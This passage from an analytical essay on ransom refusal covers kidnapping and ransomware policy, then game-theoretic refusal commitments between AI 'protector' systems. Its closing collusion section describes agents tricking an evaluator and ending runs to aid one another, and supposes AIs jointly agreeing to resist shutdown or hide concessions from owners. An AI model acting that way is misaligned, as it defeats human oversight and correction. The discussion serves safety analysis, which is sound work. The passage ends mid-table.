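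This is weak evidence that the ransom caused more kidnappings, because those 12 people were taken in only a few attacks and the increase had started earlier. *Is the Islamic State Sahel Province kidnapping more foreigners?* (2025), from the conflict monitor ACLED, puts the usual rate at two to four abductions of foreigners a year in the central Sahel and describes the first weeks of 2025 as already abnormal. JNIM threatened foreign businesses in June, and at least 22 foreigners had been kidnapped by the end of October. Héni Nsaibia, an analyst at ACLED, told the BBC that JNIM takes foreigners partly to damage Mali's economy and weaken its military government. The Emirati ransom did not start the increase, though it may have prolonged it. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) concluded that ransoms had encouraged JNIM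 to see kidnapping as a key source of revenue.

As far as anyone has reported, the later victims' countries had no part in the Emirati deal. The BBC counted 89 foreigners kidnapped in Africa in 2025, of whom 38 were Chinese and 14 were Indian. Western countries were less exposed. JNIM released two Bosnians without a ransom in late October, and Nsaibia believes that it was trying to avoid kidnapping Americans and Europeans to gain international credibility. A Western government could therefore have had few citizens kidnapped in Mali that year whether or not it paid ransoms.

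The evidence that the ransom paid for other violence is stronger. ADF Magazine's *JNIM Takes Aim at Illegal Chinese Miners in Mali* (2026) cites an estimate that JNIM's economic activities bring in about $100 million a year, so $50 million would be about half a year's income. The UN experts wrote that the ransom was key to financing JNIM's offensive across Mali. In April 2026, JNIM and its separatist allies attacked the capital and several other towns, and killed the defense minister. If the experts are right, the ransom that freed three people also put many Malians in more danger.

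### The pledge as an agreement against free-riding

The Security Council's sanctions committee is responsible for enforcing the ransom rule. Resolution 2161 directs it to identify possible breaches and decide what to do about each. Its members are the same 15 states that sit on the Council, so a government accused of paying a ransom may help decide its own case. In February 2026 the committee had no chair, so the Council's president forwarded the Monitoring Team's report. According to Security Council Report (2026), Council members had still not agreed on that year's committee chairs by August, when the Monitoring Team was due to brief the committee.

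The Monitoring Team can evidently find out where a ransom went, but it did not publicly say in its August report who had paid. Other checks rely on governments' honesty. The Counter-ISIL Finance Group (2015), a coalition of governments that tries to cut off the Islamic State's funding, asked states to report to the Monitoring Team on what they were doing to prevent ransoms, but a government that has secretly paid one is unlikely to report it.

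Neither resolution sets a penalty for a state that pays. The committee can put people, companies and groups that finance al-Qaeda on the sanctions list, but it is not designed for governments. In principle, an intermediary who delivers a ransom therefore risks more than the government that sends it. In the earlier example with four protectors, a protector that considered only its own wards gained 5 by conceding while the others refused. A pledge without a penalty for breaking it would not reduce that gain.

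Refusing can be far more costly. In 2009, al-Qaeda's North African branch was holding Edwin Dyer, a British citizen, along with a German and a Swiss couple. Newser's *How Europe Nations Fund Half of al-Qaeda's Budget*, a summary of the New York Times investigation, says that Britain did not pay and the kidnappers killed Dyer. The others went free after their governments reportedly paid $10.7 million. The Swiss authorities deny the allegations, according to Swissinfo's *Pay or let die?*

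Resolution 2133 would not have spread Britain's loss among other countries. The preamble recognizes a need to support victims, but the Council created no fund for them and did not require countries to help another country whose refusal benefits them. The G8 governments promised one another information, expertise and resources for rescues where feasible. This could reduce the loss from refusing if a rescue succeeds, but it would not help the family of a hostage who dies.

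A government can also hide a concession or have someone else make it. It can describe the money as aid, let a company pay, or rely on the country where the kidnapping happened to release prisoners. Resolution 2161 makes the first two methods illegal if the money goes to a listed group, but someone still has to prove who provided it. Protectors could use similar methods. The hospital protector might refuse to give up computing capacity while a contractor quietly lends the threatener the same amount.

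### Whether the resolution changed behavior

Resolution 2133 did lead to further work that might make paying ransoms harder. Less than five months later, the Council adopted Resolution 2161, which had stricter wording. In 2015 the Counter-ISIL Finance Group asked states to encourage insurers to exclude payments to sanctioned groups from their kidnap policies. That year the Global Counterterrorism Forum also added recommendations to the Algiers Memorandum. The Forum's *Preventing Kidnapping for Ransom* describes a manual now used to train officials to apply them. These steps are most likely to affect companies and insurers, because courts and regulators can punish them more easily than they can punish governments.

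A shared rule may also help a government refuse. Ministers facing a hostage's family or a company that wants to pay can point to an international commitment instead of defending their own choice. This reduces their discretion a little, which is what Mankiw recommended for governments tempted to negotiate. Accused governments also deny paying, which suggests they expect an open payment to damage their reputation.

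But several of these signs of restraint predate the resolution. France had repeatedly denied paying ransoms, and in 2010 it had decided to pay fewer of them, so any later decline in French payments may have had little to do with Resolution 2133. Prices also don't suggest that ransoms became harder to obtain. Before the resolution, Britain estimated an average ransom of $2.5 million per foreign hostage. In 2026, security sources told Reuters that the usual range was $4 million to $6 million. These figures cover different groups and regions and are not adjusted for inflation, so they do not show that the resolution failed. However, it did not prevent the Emirati ransom, the highest known in the region.

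Successful refusals are harder to find than ransom payments. A government that quietly turned down a demand because of Resolution 2133 may have left no public trace of its decision, whereas a $50 million ransom attracts journalists and UN investigators. To measure the resolution's effect, researchers would need to compare how often kidnappers obtained concessions before and after 2014. Jenkins's figures for each group of countries end in 2013, so they cover only the earlier period.

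## Ransomware pledges, payment bans and private limits on ransom

Resolution 2133 concerned hostages. Other responses to extortion include a pledge among governments, laws against paying, a limit on ransoms that kidnap insurers enforce among themselves, and a public list of shops that refuse to pay the Sicilian Mafia. These arrangements differ in whom they bind, how others learn of a payment, and who suffers the consequences of refusing.

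### A pledge among governments

Ransomware is malicious software that attackers use to lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Governments and international bodies cooperate against it in the Counter Ransomware Initiative, which the United States launched in 2021. In the initiative's *CRI joint statement on ransomware payments* (2023), members agreed that "relevant institutions" under their national governments' authority "should not pay" ransomware demands. The statement leaves each government to decide which institutions are relevant, and a footnote adds that the commitment applies in accordance with domestic laws and regulations.

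It isn't entirely clear who made the pledge. Another footnote lists 47 of the Initiative's 50 members at the time, omitting the European Union, Papua New Guinea and Uruguay, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that all 50 had endorsed the statement.

The pledge does not cover most potential victims. In the United States, it leaves out private companies and state and local governments, the analyst Katell Thielemann told Cybersecurity Dive. American victims paid $1.5 billion in ransoms between May 2022 and June 2023, according to a US official. Thielemann doubted that such statements matter much to an organization under attack, and pointed to two casino companies hacked that September. Caesars paid about $15 million, the Wall Street Journal reported. MGM refused to pay, and told investors that the attack had cost it about $100 million.

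The statement provides no way to detect a payment and no penalty for making one. But members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative (2023) did commit to help any member respond if ransomware hit its government or essential services. The US Treasury also pledged to share data on the cryptocurrency wallets that ransomware gangs use. If exchanges then refuse to convert money from those wallets, a ransom is worth less to the gang.

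The following year, the United States created a fund that could pay for rapid assistance after an attack, and Australia opened a website where members can ask one another for help, according to the Counter Ransomware Initiative (2024). A member qualifies for assistance whether or not the victim pays the ransom, so the help makes refusing easier but offers no extra reward for it.

Few members have used the website. Five asked for help through it in the year before the October 2025 summit, when the Initiative had 74 members. At that summit they were still exploring a better assistance mechanism. They also admitted, in the Counter Ransomware Initiative's *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025), that they were "failing to deter or degrade" ransomware gangs. By October 2026 membership had reached 76, but that month's summit ended without a published joint statement, a break with earlier meetings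 noted by Pérez-Alonso (2026), in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*

An exercise at the 2025 summit showed how the pledge can fail in practice. People from about 20 government bodies and ten private organizations worked through an imaginary attack on connected companies in several countries (Flores Bustamante and Vish, 2026, *Counter Ransomware Initiative Tabletop Exercise*). In the second phase, a victim began the process of paying and notified the authorities. Participants said governments can give such a victim contradictory directions. One government may quietly let the victim pay in order to trace the money, while another tells the victim to break off contact with the attackers because of sanctions.

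Participants also said that refusing to pay takes considerable time, coordination and resources. Police sometimes have tools that unlock the data without payment, but victims don't always know about them, and participants could not agree on how to distribute them. A protector might likewise concede because nobody told it in time that another protector knew how to restore the hospitals' power.

### Bans that cover some victims

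Britain intends to turn the pledge into law for part of its economy. On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would ban schools, councils, hospitals and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, from paying ransomware demands. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the measures will go into a National Security Bill, so the ban is not yet in force. The government will also spend £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves and recover.

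Medium and large organizations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days. An earlier plan would have made victims outside the ban tell officials before paying, so that officials could block payments that breached sanctions. The new plan requires them to disclose a payment only after they make it (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*).

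For security reasons, the government will not publish a full list of the infrastructure operators that the ban covers. A spokesperson did not answer when Martin asked how the ban could deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. Attackers can recognize a hospital or a council, but perhaps not every covered company.

In the earlier 13*q* − 4 model, suppose that 100 organizations would all pay ransoms, and that a ban stops 30 of them from paying. An attacker that can't tell which ones will refuse still gains 5.1 on average from a random threat, so it threatens all 100. Random threats become unprofitable only if the ban stops at least 70 from paying. If the attacker knows which 30 will refuse, it threatens only the other 70.

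Many people who answered the government's consultation expected attacks to shift in this way. They warned that criminals would turn to organizations below any legal threshold, and some said that leaving out the suppliers of public bodies would make those suppliers targets. Others asked whether a company could pay through a foreign branch. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) gives these figures for the 233 survey responses:

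| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Should the government impose the ban? | 72% yes, 23% no |
| Would it deter attacks on the organizations it covers? | 60% thought so |
| Should there be exceptions? | 43% yes, 40% no |
| Which penalties are appropriate? | 44% chose civil penalties, 31% criminal ones |

These are opinions from people who chose to respond, so they are weak evidence of what attackers will do. Respondents were split over exceptions, which supporters mainly wanted for threats to life, critical services or national security. But an exception for threats to life would show attackers which threats still work, and every threat against the humans an AI system protects could be a threat to life.

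Private companies seem to want others to refuse to pay ransoms. *Ransomware payment ban* (Horton, 2025) reports a survey by the security company Semperis in which private firms overwhelmingly supported a ban for the public sector, though most said they would defy one that applied to them. The same survey found that 83% of British public bodies had paid a ransom in the past year. That figure is hard to believe for all public bodies, and may cover only those that were attacked.

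Two US states have had bans since 2022. North Carolina forbids state agencies, local governments, schools and public universities to pay ransoms. Its law has no exceptions, according to The Record's *An inside look into states efforts to ban govt ransomware payments*, but a task force that includes the National Guard gives victims technical help and can send people on site. Florida's law covers state agencies, counties and municipalities. It seems to leave out school districts and universities, and to let officials talk to attackers, which North Carolina forbids (Mondaq's *Florida follows North Carolina in prohibiting state agencies from paying ransoms*).

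No available evidence suggests that these bans reduced attacks. In January 2024 Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to ransomware, said it had not yet seen a decline in the states concerned. Vumetric's *Ransomware payment rates drop to new low* (2024) also cites Coveware's warning that victims may stop reporting attacks if paying is illegal. Such underreporting would make a ban look more effective than it is. Comparitech's *Ransomware attacks on US government organizations have cost over $1.09 billion* treats the bans as a failure because Florida suffered 2024's largest government data breach through ransomware. But one large breach is poor evidence because it doesn't show how many attacks Florida would have suffered without the law.

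In a survey of 270 technology managers in state and local government by the security company Sophos, 34% reported a ransomware attack, a rate 51% lower than in an earlier survey (Mahendru, 2024, *The state of ransomware in state and local government 2024*). IBM's *What's behind the 51% drop in ransomware attacks?* cites experts who credit governments' growing reluctance to pay, which may have made other sectors more attractive to attackers. But the survey did not compare places with and without bans, and IBM also credits police action against the gangs.

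Florida's narrower law allows a better test because it bans payments by counties but not by school districts. If attackers respond to bans, attacks in Florida should have shifted from counties toward school districts, with no such shift in North Carolina, where neither may pay. Government Technology's *Banning ransomware payments brings new challenges* reports that Jen Ellis, who co-chairs a task force on ransomware, thought single-state bans were too small to have much effect on the problem.

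### Italy's frozen assets

Italy's Law 82 of 1991 tries to stop families from raising ransoms by requiring judges to freeze the property of a kidnapping victim and close relatives. It also forbids insurance against ransoms and punishes people who help to deliver one, except close relatives. Prosecutors can ask a judge to release money for a payment that the police control, for instance to catch the kidnappers. The law comes close to Mankiw's remedy of removing discretion, because a family that wants to pay may be unable to.

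Kidnapping for ransom later almost disappeared in Italy, but the law was only part of the reason. Kidnappings had peaked at about 75 in 1977 and fallen steeply before 1991, as the police improved and criminals found safer ways to make money.

Families also got around the freeze. They could borrow from friends, and they had a reason to hide a kidnapping from the authorities. In 1997 kidnappers seized Giuseppe Soffiantini, a businessman from near Brescia, and cut pieces from his ears to pressure his family. They released him after about eight months, reportedly for 5 billion lire. The law had made paying the ransom slower and harder, and Soffiantini suffered because of the delay.

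Protectors could copy the freeze by requiring someone else's approval for any transfer of computing capacity. A threatener that knew this would have less reason to make demands, unless it believed that harming the wards enough would get the transfer approved.

### Insurers who limit the price

Kidnap insurers rarely refuse to pay, but they try to make kidnapping less rewarding by keeping ransoms low and negotiations slow. Anja Shortland describes their methods in her book *Kidnap* (2019). A small group of insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, dominates the business. Their policies provide a professional negotiator. The customer has to raise the ransom and claim it back afterwards, and must usually keep the policy secret so that kidnappers do not learn that an insurer will cover the ransom.

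The negotiator starts with a low offer and raises it slowly, in ever smaller steps, until the kidnappers conclude that the family or company has nothing left. A quick, generous offer would suggest that the kidnappers could get more. They also have to feed and guard their hostage and avoid the police, so each week of bargaining reduces their profit.

The group of insurers is small, so one that overpays bears more of the cost of the higher ransoms that follow than a family does, since the family will probably never deal with kidnappers again. The insurers also depend on one another for business and information, so they can punish a member that pays too much.

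In the 13*q* − 4 model, a price limit reduces spillover. If threats cost the same as before and protectors can cap the concession at an amount *G* below 10, random threats are profitable only when the share of conceders is above 4/(*G* + 3).

| Value of a concession | Share of conceders above which random threats pay | Gain from threatening a known conceder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 31% | 9 |
| 5 | 50% | 4 |
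| 2 | 80% | 1 |
| 1 | Random threats never pay | 0 |

With a limit of 2, the threatener would leave all four protectors alone even if three were conceders, as long as it could not tell which three. If the threatener started with resources of 4, a concession would also fund only one more failed threat instead of three. The next victim's protector would face a demand based on a price of 2.

Shortland reports that nearly all insured hostages come home alive, though these hostages had professional help and mostly faced kidnappers who wanted money. Outsiders can undo the insurers' work by overpaying, as the United Arab Emirates reportedly did in Mali. Since 2015, British law has forbidden insurers to reimburse ransoms paid to terrorists, so the insurers' methods mainly apply to ordinary criminals and pirates.

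Limits on ransom would work better against some AI threats than others. Kidnappers can wait because a living hostage keeps his value, but the hospital protector has only until tonight. Software needs no guards or food, so an AI threatener may lose very little by waiting. If it loses 0.01 by preparing a threat, it gains by threatening any protector known to concede more than that. Protectors would then have to keep their concessions close to zero, which is almost the same as refusing.

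### Sicilian shops that refused together

In January 1991 Libero Grassi, who owned a clothing factory in Palermo, published an open letter refusing to pay the Mafia protection money (*pizzo*). Few other business owners supported him, and the Mafia killed him that August. Because he had refused alone, the Mafia could use him as a warning to others.

Addiopizzo ("goodbye, *pizzo*") began in Palermo in 2004, when a group of young people covered the city with stickers saying that a people that pays *pizzo* has no dignity. The group recruited customers before shops, and thousands of people promised to buy from businesses that refused to pay. In 2006 it published a list of about 100 such businesses. No shop had to come forward alone, and each could expect some extra trade in return for the risk. The list later grew to more than 1,000 businesses.

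The group checks businesses before listing them and can remove any that pay. When police arrested the Mafia boss Salvatore Lo Piccolo in 2007, they found records of who was paying him. That year Sicily's main employers' association decided to expel members that paid *pizzo*.

After Grassi's murder, Italy also created a fund to compensate businesses that suffer damage for refusing extortion. Unlike the Counter Ransomware Initiative's assistance, this money goes to victims who refuse to pay or who stop paying. Rodolfo Guajana reopened with public help after arsonists destroyed his hardware warehouse in Palermo in 2007.

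Researchers have learned more about how the movement grew than about how much extortion it prevented. *Values against Violence* (Vaccaro and Palazzo, 2015) found that activists won support by appealing to values that Sicilians already shared, such as dignity. *Resisting the extortion racket* (Battisti, Lavezzi and colleagues, 2018) compared firms that joined with firms that did not, and found that a firm's characteristics and its neighborhood both affected whether it joined. A lower rate of extortion among members could therefore partly reflect the kind of firm that joins.

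Mafia informers have reportedly said that extortionists avoid listed shops because those shops go to the police. If so, the list protects its members, as the model predicts for cases where threateners can recognize refusers. It may do little for unlisted shops, and could even lead extortionists to target them instead.

### The features that helped

| Arrangement | How a payment comes to light | What happens to those who pay | Result so far |
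| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter Ransomware Initiative pledge | No set procedure | Nothing | Members say they are failing to deter gangs |
| Planned British ban | Compulsory reports from medium and large organizations | The 2025 response left penalties open | Not yet in force |
| Bans in North Carolina and Florida | Mostly through the victim's own report | They break state law | No clear fall in attacks |
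| Italy's 1991 law | Police and judges monitor the family's assets | Helpers face prosecution, but close relatives do not | Kidnapping almost ended, but had already fallen steeply |
| Lloyd's insurers (overpaying) | Claims, and information that insurers share | Higher costs and pressure from other insurers | Low ransoms and few deaths among insured hostages |
| Addiopizzo | Checks, police work and seized Mafia records | Removal from the list and loss of customers | Members seem safer; the effect on others is unclear |

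Visible membership helped most in Palermo, where both extortionists and customers could see who refused to pay. The British plan loses some of this benefit by keeping part of its list secret. Protectors would benefit most from visibility if nearly all of them joined, because otherwise a threatener could see which ones concede.

The Lloyd's insurers benefited from having few decision-makers, who could watch one another and bore the consequences of the prices they set. The Initiative's pledge covers the governments of dozens of countries, but the decision to pay often belongs to a company or local council that never signed it. The four protectors are few enough to resemble the insurers, as long as their owners can't make concessions separately.

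Shared support for victims reduces the temptation to give in when that temptation is strongest. North Carolina's task force can restore a county's systems, and Italy's fund can replace burned property. No fund can bring back a patient who dies because the power was cut, so support for protectors would have to arrive during the threat, for example as emergency generators or spare hospital beds.

Penalties worked best where the people imposing them had something the payer needed, such as customers or insurance business. In the earlier example, the hospital protector's patients gain 5 from a concession, so the penalty must exceed 5 to change a purely selfish choice. A penalty just above 5 is enough only if it is nearly certain. If other protectors discover only half of all concessions, the penalty must exceed 10.

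## Refusal agreements between AIs that can inspect or resemble each other

An AI system might be able to show other systems how it will respond to a threat, because they could read the program that will make the decision. A government that pledges not to pay ransoms has no comparable way to show other governments what it will do once kidnappers hold one of its citizens. The AI system could then make a *conditional commitment*, a binding promise whose terms depend on what others have committed to do. The hospital protector could promise to refuse threats as long as the other protectors' programs also refuse them, and each protector could check the others' programs before relying on the promise.

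### Programs that read one another

Suppose there are two protectors and, as before, a concession by either one gives its own wards 8 units of benefit but later does 12 units of harm, split equally between the two protectors' wards.

| | Second protector refuses | Second protector concedes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First protector refuses | 0 for each group | −6 for the first, +2 for the second |
| First protector concedes | +2 for the first, −6 for the second | −4 for each group |

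Conceding is better by 2 whatever the other protector does, so two selfish protectors both concede and end up at −4.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the rules of such games so that each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose both protectors submit a program now known as CliqueBot, which refuses if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise concedes. The two texts match, so both programs refuse and each group gets 0. If one protector submits anything else, CliqueBot concedes, and the protector that switched gets −4 at best. The two copies therefore form a *program equilibrium*, a set of programs that can read each other and from which no player gains by submitting a different program.

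Tennenholtz also proved a version for any number of players. Each program compares the text of all the others with its own. If one differs, the rest do whatever limits that player's payoff most. With four protectors, the three with matching programs concede, which leaves the fourth with −4 instead of 0.

CliqueBot's weakness is that the texts must match exactly. In *49*, a podcast episode (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such programs, pointed out that a single extra space would break the match. So would reversing the order of the rule to read "if the programs differ, concede, otherwise refuse." A routine software update to the hospital protector could therefore make the other three start conceding.

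Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. He thought the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

### Refusing on the strength of a proof

A program can instead try to prove what the other will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes one called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), or DupocBot. For protectors, cooperating means refusing threats and defecting means conceding. DupocBot checks whether any string of characters up to a fixed length is a valid proof that the other program will refuse. It refuses if it finds one and concedes otherwise.

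No other program can exploit DupocBot. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so whenever DupocBot refuses, the other program does too.

When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both refuse, provided that the limit on proof length is high enough. Each copy refuses only if it can prove that the other will, which in turn depends on what the other can prove. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, explains why this apparently endless regress does not leave both conceding.

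1. The code shows that if R has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and refuse. R will then be true.
2. Logic makes it possible to construct a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, then R is true".
3. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that S has one. Together with S itself, this gives a proof of R.
4. By step 1, R is then true. So if S has a proof, R is true.
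5. That is exactly what S means, so steps 1 to 4 amount to a proof of S.
6. Since S has a proof, R is true by step 4. Written out in full, this reasoning is a proof of R. Both programs find it and refuse.

The programs never have to wait for each other, because the proof is about their code rather than their past actions. Small differences in the code don't matter as long as the proof still holds.

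Designers of protectors cannot judge a refusal rule by how cooperative it sounds. CUPOD, or CupodBot, is more generous than DupocBot because it refuses unless it finds a proof that the other program will concede, yet two copies of it both concede. The reasoning is the same as for DupocBot, with R now meaning "both programs concede". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a particular proof system, that DupocBot concedes and CupodBot refuses when the two meet. This settled a question that Critch and colleagues had left open.

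*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives a shorter proof for groups, stated for three agents. Applied to four protectors, the proof uses the statement E, "all four refuse". The group counts as trustworthy if a proof of E would be enough to make E true. Each protector refuses if it can prove that the group is trustworthy.

1. If E is true, the group is trustworthy by definition. A proof of E can therefore be turned into a proof of trustworthiness.
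2. A proof of trustworthiness makes all four refuse. So a proof of E would make E true.
3. That is what trustworthiness means, so the group has just proved that it is trustworthy. All four refuse.

*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* extends this to agents that act on probabilities instead of proof. The group cooperates when the evidence that it will do so exceeds every member's threshold. One very cautious protector could therefore prevent an agreement that would satisfy the other three.

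These proofs work for short, clear programs, but today's most capable AI systems are neural networks with huge numbers of parameters. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that proving anything about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, suggest writing an agent's policy as ordinary source code and letting language models interpret it. But a language model's interpretation is only approximate, so it lacks the guarantee that makes DupocBot impossible to exploit.

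### Running the other program

A program can also predict another by running it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates (in this case, refuses the threat) with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's action. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 10%, the chain of simulations is ten runs long on average. The last run refuses without simulating its opponent, and every earlier run copies that refusal.

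This rule works even if nobody can interpret the other program, but it is slightly exploitable. A protector using it would still refuse 10% of the time against one that always concedes, so in the two-protector game its wards would lose 0.2 on average.

The method fails with four protectors. Each run would start three more runs 90% of the time, or 2.7 on average, so the number of simulations could grow without end. Simulating only one other protector, chosen at random, instead makes it hard to assign blame. If the coastal state's protector sees the shipping company's protector concede in a simulation, it can't tell whether that protector conceded first or was responding to another's concession.

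Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list sets how many layers of simulation the programs can run, and each simulated program gets fewer layers than the one simulating it. Each program can then simulate all the others and still finish. The protectors would need a source of random numbers that they all trusted, because simulation without one cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

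| Result | Number of players | What the programs need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tennenholtz's matching programs | Any number | Identical text |
| DupocBot and CupodBot, from Critch and colleagues | Two | Code that allows proofs about behavior |
| Simulation, from Oesterheld | Two | The ability to run the other program |
| Simulation, from Cooper and colleagues | Any number | Shared random numbers for the full range of outcomes |
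| Group proof, from *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* | Stated for three | Proofs about the whole group |
| Machine-checked results, from Duclaux and colleagues | Two | Code that allows proofs about behavior |

### A refusal program for four protectors

Each protector could submit the following program, where k is the number of other protectors that must refuse and L is the maximum length of a proof:

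```
REFUSE(k):
    count = 0
    for each of the other three protectors:
        search all proofs of up to L characters
        if one proves that the protector's program outputs "refuse":
            count = count + 1
    if count is at least k:
        output "refuse"
    else:
        output "concede"
```

The output is a policy that applies to any later threat. REFUSE(3) refuses only if all the others do, REFUSE(2) still refuses if one of the others concedes, and REFUSE(0) always refuses.

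If all four protectors run the same version, they all refuse. Löb's theorem also applies to REFUSE(2) when one protector always concedes. Let R now mean "the other three refuse". A proof of R would show each of the three that the other two refuse, which is enough for it to refuse too. R would then be true, and the rest of the argument is the same as before.

The versions differ in what happens when some protectors concede regardless. The table uses the earlier payoffs for four selfish protectors. When one concedes, its own wards gain 5 and each of the other groups loses 3.

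| Program that the remaining protectors run | One protector always concedes | Two protectors always concede |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REFUSE(3) | Everyone gets −4 | Everyone gets −4 |
| REFUSE(2) | The conceder gets +5, the others −3 | Everyone gets −4 |
| REFUSE(0) | The conceder gets +5, the others −3 | The conceders get +2, the others −6 |

REFUSE(3) removes the incentive to free-ride, because a protector that switches to conceding ends up with −4 instead of 0. But one faulty or badly governed protector can make the whole agreement collapse. A threatener could even set up a fake protector, get it admitted to the group and have it concede. The punishment is also somewhat perverse, because the other three protectors respond to a dangerous concession by making more.

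REFUSE(2) holds if one protector concedes, but that protector gets 5. A second protector would get −4 by conceding and −3 by refusing, so each protector wants to be the only one that concedes. Unconditional refusal is the easiest promise to check and never collapses, but a selfish protector always gains by conceding.

REFUSE(2) fits protectors that value everyone's wards equally in the earlier examples, where refusing was best when at most one other protector conceded. With 100 protectors and the earlier tipping point of 31 conceders, each would need proof that at least 69 others refuse.

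Unconditional refusal looks better if the threatener can recognize refusers and doesn't want to harm one as a warning to others. A group also has less need to make its refusals conditional if it has another way to punish AIs that concede.

### How much the protectors need to see

Real protectors would probably see only part of one another's workings, because their owners might keep the code secret or let outsiders test a system without inspecting it. Duclaux and colleagues studied this situation in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the other program's full text. It cooperates if those probabilities make it likely enough that it is facing a program it would cooperate with.

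The researchers used a library of eight short programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the information removes. At each level, they worked out the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs had information about how other programs behave and required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50% confidence, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behavior and 0.07 for information about how similar their code was. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

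If protectors resembled these programs, partial inspection could be enough for an agreement, but a small loss of transparency could also end one, so a threatener would have a reason to interfere with inspections. The exact thresholds depend on the payoffs and on the eight programs, so they are weak evidence about real AI systems. Duclaux and colleagues call their programs toys and see closing the gap between them and large neural networks as a major task for later work.

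The mathematics is better supported. The team produced about 159,000 lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the code, but this does not affect correctness because Lean accepts only valid proofs.

Some matchups between programs remain unsolved and depend on whether one program can prove, within its length limit, that another program's search will fail. Such a proof can be longer than the search allows. Protectors could avoid some of these cases by using rules like REFUSE(k), where refusal follows from finding a proof. A rule such as "refuse unless the demand turns out to be a fair trade" is harder for others to verify, because they have to prove that the search for a fair trade will fail.

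### The danger of collusion

Duclaux and colleagues present their main finding as a warning, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check or report one another, and mutual cooperation would then mean that both stay silent. They cite the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face as a reason for concern. In that incident, OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

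Businesses can also collude through conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers that promise to match any competitor's lower price. A rival that cuts its price then wins no customers, so all of them can charge as much as a monopolist would, even though the promise appears to benefit customers.

Protectors that can promise "I will refuse threats if you do" could also promise "I will resist being shut down if you do". They might also agree to treat their owners' instructions as threats, or to hide one another's concessions. An agreement to refuse threats is already uncomfortably close to these, because it works only if the hospital protector still refuses when the ventilators are at risk and the patients' families beg it to concede.

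Its owners, however, can agree to this beforehand. They can also keep the right to withdraw, but if they could withdraw at once, the threatener would pressure them instead of the protector. A notice period of, say, 30 days would keep the refusal in force tonight and still leave humans in control in the long run. The patients may still not have agreed, since they may have had no say in what the owners chose.

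Owners can also limit what protectors learn about one another. They could publish the refusal program and keep everything else private, or have human inspectors confirm that each protector runs the approved version. The protectors would then know enough to rely on one another's refusals, but less about whether they could rely on one another for anything else. Duclaux and colleagues similarly conclude that designers should control what AI systems can know about one another, though they did not test disclosure limited to one subject. Limiting disclosure would help least with copies of the same model, which already know a great deal about one another.

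### Copies that choose alike

If all four protectors are copies of one AI model with the same instructions, they might make *correlated decisions*, which are choices that tend to match because the agents reason in the same or a similar way. Oesterheld said in Filan's interview that people rarely face opponents very similar to themselves, but that it is quite normal for a computer program to have several copies.

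If the threatener makes the same demand of all four copies and they always choose alike, they will either all refuse and get 0 or all concede and get −4. No copy can get the +5 for conceding alone. On this view, each copy should refuse even if it cares only about its own wards and has no way to punish the others.

Many decision theorists would object that one copy's choice does not *cause* the others'. The hospital protector's patients are better off by 5 if it concedes, whatever the other three do. Both sides accept these payoffs, so the dispute is over whether an agent should consider what its choice reveals about its copies' choices.

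The copies' situations also differ, since the threatener may have approached only one of them. The hospital protector knows that its own patients are in danger, so it may reason differently from a copy that is merely watching. An updateless protector, like the refusers in *Blackmail, continued*, sets that difference aside and keeps to the policy that looked best before the threatener chose a target. If each was equally likely to be the target, a policy of conceding would have been worth

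¼ × 5 + ¾ × (−3) = −1

to each group. Refusing is worth 0, so an updateless protector refuses, even after it learns that its own wards are the ones at risk.

The argument weakens as more of the protectors reason differently. If the threatener makes the same demand of everyone and m copies concede together, the humans each copy protects gain 8 but lose 3m.

| Copies among the four protectors | Value to each copy's wards if all the copies concede |
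| --- | --- |
| 4 | −4 |
| 3 | −1 |
| 2 | +2 |
| 1 | +5 |

Two copies would therefore concede, even if their choices matched perfectly. In a larger group with the same total harm from each concession, copies would do better by refusing only if they made up more than two thirds of the protectors. If four protectors are imperfect copies of one another, refusing is better only if one protector's concession raises the probability that each of the others concedes by more than 5/9.

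Copies also share flaws. Suppose each protector has a 5% chance of having a flaw that makes it concede, such as failing to recognize a cleverly worded demand as a threat. These flaws might be independent in four separately built protectors, but if the four are copies, either all of them have the flaw or none do.

| Event | Four independent designs | Four copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
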